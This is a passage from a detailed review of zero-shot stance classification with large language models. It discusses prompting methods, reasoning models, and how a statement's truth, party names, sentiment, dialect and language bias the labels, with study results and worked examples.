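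Weinzierl and Harabagiu chose their final method on training and validation data before they ran the test, so their results aren't inflated by choosing a method for its test scores. Their method is still zero-shot in the sense that the prompt contains no labelled posts, but labelled posts guided its design. A plain prompt that nobody has refined in the same way is therefore at a disadvantage when compared with it.

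A method's advantage may also shrink as models improve. On SemEval, Tree-of-Counterfactual prompting beat ordinary chain-of-thought by 6.6 points with GPT-4 in one paper and by 2.2 points with DeepSeek-V4 in another, although the two tests differed in other ways.

Independent trials can understate how much elaborate prompts help. Cruickshank and Ng gave six-step procedures to models that often couldn't give a one-word answer when asked for one, and Beck and colleagues restricted the output. Niu and Zhang found that none of 13 techniques beat a plain prompt, but they tested only tweets that the same model had rated as hard. These trials show only that elaborate prompts don't reliably help. The best reason to try one is GPT-4's large improvement on CoVaxFrames, where the targets were full statements.

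Asking the model to check its own label is an alternative that takes fewer resources, but it can fail in the same way. Beck and colleagues had each model review its first answer. On the German tweets, the review corrected 25.5% of the labels and made 8.0% incorrect, mainly because it changed many answers to *neutral*, the gold label for 80% of those tweets. On SemEval, it corrected 11.3% and made 22.6% incorrect.

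### Models that reason without being asked

Newer models often reason before they answer, even without being prompted to. Zhang and colleagues tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1. With only the background passages and explicit labels, it beat GPT-4o by 2.1 points on SemEval, 0.4 on P-Stance and 1.2 on Weibo. Adding MSME's experts raised its scores by a further 3.8 to 7.4 points, so the extra steps still helped a model that already reasons on its own.

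Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 got their results on VAST and the Chinese conversations with reasoning switched off, which shows that current models can do well without it. Those tests didn't include a second run with reasoning switched on.

A team with labelled posts can test this by changing only the reasoning setting and keeping the model and prompt the same. As with two sets of label words, only the posts that exactly one setting gets right help show which is more accurate. Rerunning each setting unchanged shows how many labels change by chance. Any gain has to justify the extra cost. At the VAST price, four calls to GPT-5.6 per post would cost at least $5,200 per million posts, and more if the model writes several paragraphs about each post.

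## Whether truth, politics or dialect sways the label

One-sided errors can distort the totals more than balanced errors, even when accuracy is the same. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 posts support a rumour and 300 refute it, and that a model gives the opposite label to 60 of these 600 posts. If 30 of the errors go in each direction, both totals are still 300. If all 60 are supporting posts labelled as refutations, the totals become 240 and 360, and an even split looks like a clear majority against the rumour. One-sided errors also create false differences between groups of posts if they are more common in one group than another, as in the earlier example of two platforms.

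Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found one-sided errors in three small open models. According to the gold labels, 67.5% of 280 tweets about legal abortion opposed it. Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labeled 43.9% as opposed, Zephyr labeled only 27.9% that way, and all three used *none* too often. A correct total doesn't prove that the labels are unbiased. Zephyr labeled 43.0% of another set of tweets as hate speech, which was exactly the true share, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the others.

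These counts show more errors in one direction than the other, but they don't show why. The cause could be facts the model learned in training, a political leaning, the writer's dialect or the language of the post. Separating these causes requires tests that vary one and hold the rest constant.

### Knowing that a statement is false

Training data contains fact-checks as well as rumours, so a model may have learned that vaccinated people don't emit Bluetooth signals. That knowledge can help the model recognise the joke about the vaccinated father, because the rumour's absurdity reveals the joke. It becomes a bias if the model labels a sincere believer's post *refutes* or *neither* because the belief is false.

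A test for this needs pairs of true and false statements that are otherwise alike, with matching posts:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The Covid jab can make your arm sore. | The Covid jab can make your arm magnetic. |
| Supporting post | "It's real, my arm was sore for two days." | "It's real, my arm was magnetic for two days." |
| Refuting post | "Nonsense, it doesn't make anyone's arm sore." | "Nonsense, it doesn't make anyone's arm magnetic." |

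Suppose that, over many such pairs, a model correctly labels 92% of the supporting posts when the statement is true and 80% when it is false, but 78% of the refuting posts when it is true and 90% when it is false. This suggests a truth bias, because accuracy on false statements falls for supporting posts but rises for refuting ones. If false statements were just harder to judge, it would fall for both. People should label the posts too, because some readers will take the magnetic arm for a joke.

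Nobody appears to have published a test of whether truth sways stance labels, on current models or older ones. The closest work, *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), examined whether models can separate what somebody believes from what is true. A later version covered 24 models and 13,000 questions, and Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the results. When a user wrote "I believe that…", models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), their accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models.

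A stance prompt resembles the question about Mary, which is encouraging, but "Mary believes that…" states the belief outright, whereas a model has to infer it from a post. This leaves more room for the model's own knowledge to interfere. The gap between the two results is also a reason to present the post as a quotation from its author, as the template shown earlier does, rather than as the user's own words.

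*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that models were more likely to answer that a text entails a hypothesis if they had learned in training that the hypothesis was true, regardless of the text. The *FACT-GPT* wording, which asks about entailment, could therefore produce too many *supports* labels for true statements. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure that reduces this bias and raises accuracy, but its results are for inferences between simple sentences. For stance, making the hypothesis about the author ("The author believes that…") should help, since a model can't have memorised an unknown user's opinions.

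Fact-checking studies show how strongly a model can rely on its own knowledge over the text it is given. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to give a verdict on a claim and cite the sentences they based it on, then deleted those sentences and asked again, for several rounds. A model that relied on the evidence should soon answer that it doesn't have enough information, but the models often kept giving a verdict.

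In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models altered evidence that contradicted the correct verdict. On claims that a model had consistently judged correctly without evidence, DeepSeek-V3 kept its verdict 72% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 56%, GPT-4o mini 40% and Llama 3 8B 30%. Resisting false evidence is useful in a fact-checker but would cause errors in a stance classifier, because the label has to follow the post even when the post is wrong. However, Sun and colleagues' prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, which a stance prompt can forbid.

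A team can borrow Deng and colleagues' idea without any labelled posts. The team replaces each post with one on an unrelated subject, so the right label is always *neither*, and counts how often the model still outputs *refutes*. If that happens more often with false statements than with true ones, the model is labelling the statement rather than the post.

Training can reduce this sort of bias on other tasks. Deng and colleagues trained models on each claim with and without its evidence, and taught them to withhold a verdict when the evidence was missing. Verdicts then depended more on the evidence, with no loss of accuracy. SemEval-2026 Task 11 used a design much like the table above to test systems on logical arguments. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that the organisers crossed valid and invalid arguments with plausible and implausible content, and averaged the accuracy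 gaps between them. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a system that reached 100% accuracy with no gap on three of the four subtasks, including one in several languages. On the hardest subtask, it had 89% accuracy and a gap of 2.9 points.

Neither method is zero-shot, and neither group tested its method on stance classification. The easiest remedy is the template's instruction not to judge whether the statement is true. Including it seems sensible, but no published study has measured whether it works.

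### Party names

The best test of political bias keeps the text the same and changes who appears to have written it. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) does this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each labelled every statement's position on immigration five times, once without a party and once with each of four party names, as in "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." The table shows how three of the names changed the probability of a label, in percentage points.

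| Party named | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

Human coders in an earlier experiment with the same statements also reacted to party names, but only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. The models reacted to the centrist parties as well.

Not all of this is necessarily error. "A modern and objective immigration policy" probably does mean something different when the Freedom Party promises it, and Burnham's definition allows a reader to use that context. But a team that wants to know whether left-wing or right-wing accounts spread a rumour more would get a partly circular answer, because the accounts' politics would have influenced the labels. Removing names and handles from the prompt prevents this. It also removes context that some posts need, and Vallejo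 Vera and Driggers didn't measure the effect of losing it. The newest models in their test date from 2024, and the target was a topic rather than a reference statement.

Comparing accuracy on left-leaning and right-leaning texts is a weaker test, as Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, show without quite intending to. These are the average F1 scores of their eight models, the newest of them from 2023, with a prompt that named the target:

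| Texts | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 tweets | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Tweets on the 2016 US election | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| News articles | 0.46 | 0.38 |

A general lean to the left or right can't explain a gap that changes direction. On SemEval, Ng and colleagues counted only *favour* tweets as left-leaning and only *against* tweets as right-leaning, so a bias towards positive answers, like Flan-T5's, would also produce the same gap.

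Ng and colleagues also had the model discuss a text's political slant before labelling it. Compared with ordinary chain-of-thought, this widened the gap on the election tweets from 16 points to 24 and left the gap on SemEval about the same. On the news articles, the average score fell from 0.49 to 0.34.

### Tone and favoured targets

A model can also go wrong by treating an angry post as opposition, or by preferring one label for a particular politician. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, a different group from the one that tested label words, measured both with one index. It is the standard deviation of the recall of the labels. If a model finds 90% of the *favour* posts, 70% of the *neutral* ones and 50% of the *against* ones, the index is

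√[((90 − 70)² + (70 − 70)² + (50 − 70)²) / 3] = 16.3

The sentiment index averages this figure over positive, neutral and negative posts, and the target index averages it over the targets. Zero means the model recognises every label equally well. A high score doesn't isolate the cause, because a model that overuses *against* everywhere also gets one. But Li and colleagues also found the expected pattern directly, with too many *favour* labels on positive posts and too many *against* labels on negative ones.

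They then compared several remedies. These are the results on SemEval tweets, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-3.5, sentiment | GPT-3.5, target | Llama 2 70B, sentiment | Llama 2 70B, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 27.1 | 22.6 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Instruction to ignore the bias | 23.8 | 21.9 | 19.2 | 16.4 |
| Four examples with reasoning | 18.1 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 27.6 |
| The same, with a vote over repeated answers | 21.4 | 16.0 | 33.7 | 27.2 |
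| Calibration | 11.3 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

Telling the model to ignore sentiment, or its own attitude to the target, made little difference, changing F1 by between −1 and +4 points. Voting over repeated answers raised the sentiment index for both models on all three datasets, possibly because the answers share a bias that voting reinforces.

Calibration did much better. Li and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier that takes the post and the large model's label and reasoning, and returns a corrected label. To teach it which features to ignore, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the training posts, once changing the wording and emotion but keeping the stance, and once reversing the stance with as few changes as possible.

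This did not lower accuracy on average. With GPT-3.5, F1 rose from 73.3 to 76.2 on SemEval targets that were in the training data, and from 70.1 to 80.0 on new targets in VAST. The rewritten posts were essential for new targets, since calibration without them lowered the SemEval score on such targets from 71.5 to 61.4.

The main drawback of calibration is that it needs labelled training data, though the data can come from other targets. It is also uncertain whether calibration helps with full statements. When the calibrator was trained without tweets about SemEval's climate change statement, it lowered GPT-3.5's score on that statement from 75.2 to 71.0 but raised Llama 2's from 62.5 to 67.7. Only 26 tweets in the dataset oppose the statement, so neither change is very reliable.

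Voting across different models might work better than voting across repeated answers from one, but only if the models err in different directions. Kotte's models did so on hate speech, where Mistral and Qwen2.5 flagged far too many harmless tweets and Zephyr missed far more hateful ones than they did. On abortion, all three undercounted opposition. Together they cast an average of 0.279 + 0.439 + 0.439 = 1.157 votes for *against* per tweet. A majority takes two votes, so *against* could win on at most 58% of the tweets, while the true share was 67.5%. None of Kotte's four prompts corrected the undercount either. Chain-of-thought raised Mistral's estimate to 53.9%, and a prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered it to 37.1%.

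*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that sentiment had a small but significant effect on the ideology that zero-shot GPT and Llama models assigned to election news articles (0.034 and 0.056). The effect was not significant for human labels (0.016) or a fine-tuned GPT model (0.009). On strongly partisan subjects, the models and humans agreed on the direction of the effect. There is no comparable test of late-2026 models on stance towards full statements.

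### Dialect and reading level

Two people can take the same position in different varieties of English, and a fair classifier should recognise both equally well. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* tests this with a measure called equal opportunity:

EO = P(model answers *favour* | gold label *favour*, group A) − P(model answers *favour* | gold label *favour*, everyone else)

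If 100 tweets in African American English and 100 in Standard American English support a candidate, and the model correctly classifies 72 of the first group and 80 of the second, then equal opportunity (EO) is 0.72 − 0.80 = −0.08. A score of zero is fair. The same calculation works for tweets *against* the candidate.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Flan-T5-large. An automatic classifier sorted P-Stance tweets by dialect and found only 339 in African American English, which they compared with equally large samples of the 20,575 in Standard American English. For reading level, they used debate posts and tweets, and the Flesch formula:

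206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A 10-word sentence with 13 syllables scores 87 (easy), and a 20-word sentence with 36 syllables scores 34 (difficult). Every sample had equal numbers of texts from each group and the same balance of *favour* and *against*. The table shows the average absolute value of EO.

| | Mistral | Llama 3 | Falcon | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
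| Dialect | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Text complexity | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The abstract reports "significant stereotypes", including a link between African American dialect and opposition to Donald Trump. The results section describes "very little bias" from dialect and reports the link with Trump only for Flan-T5, as a small effect. The results section is the better guide because each model's score is an average that ignores the sign of the differences, so chance differences can't cancel and even a fair model scores above zero. If the 339 tweets were evenly divided among three politicians and two stances, each comparison would rest on about 57 tweets, and chance alone would produce a score of roughly 0.04, enough to account for all of GPT-3.5's score and about half of the other models' scores.

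Text complexity has larger and more specific effects. Most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simply written posts, and for Mistral the gap reached 0.4. Probably only about 20 simple posts in the dataset opposed marijuana, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but it is bigger than chance would usually produce. The models showed little bias on abortion. On Barack Obama, Falcon was biased in the opposite direction to Mistral, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5.

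Another problem is that some models often answered *neutral*, although the prompt didn't allow it. Llama did so for 61% of the P-Stance tweets and Mistral for 66% of the tweets used to test complexity. The groups may also differ in more than style, for instance in how often they joke. Rewriting the same post in another dialect would be a cleaner test. The study doesn't test any remedy. Its newest model dates from 2024, so the size of these effects in current models is unknown.

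### The language of the post

The broadest comparison of languages comes from Vykopal and colleagues, who had models match posts to fact-checked claims. Scores were generally lower for Slavic languages, Hungarian and Burmese. Performance fell by about 4.5% on average when the post and the claim were in different languages, and it fell most for the smaller models.

These differences persisted after everything was machine-translated into English, so language isn't their only cause. The share of relevant pairs also varied, and in English and German it was about twice the average. A model that finds 90% of the relevant pairs and wrongly accepts 10% of the others has an F1 for *relevant* of 0.84 if 30% of the pairs are relevant, but 0.64 if only 10% are. A model that is equally good at two languages can therefore get very different scores on them.

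Translation into English was still the most useful remedy. It improved results in most settings, especially for languages with little training text. In stance classification, however, translation might lose the slang and irony that reveal a joke, and this test wasn't designed to measure that loss.

There is little evidence on stance itself. The English and Chinese tests in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* differ in more than language, as noted earlier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash scored 17 and 21 points lower on the Chinese test, much larger drops than GPT-5.6's. Both models come from Chinese companies, so a shortage of Chinese training text is unlikely to be the main explanation.

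The language of the instructions may also matter. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for their own positions on 24 political issues. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to side with the country whose language the prompt used. The study tested the models' opinions rather than their labeling of posts, but a team that compares posts from both sides of such a dispute should still keep its instructions in one language. The team can then have a bilingual speaker translate a few hundred of the posts and count how many labels change.
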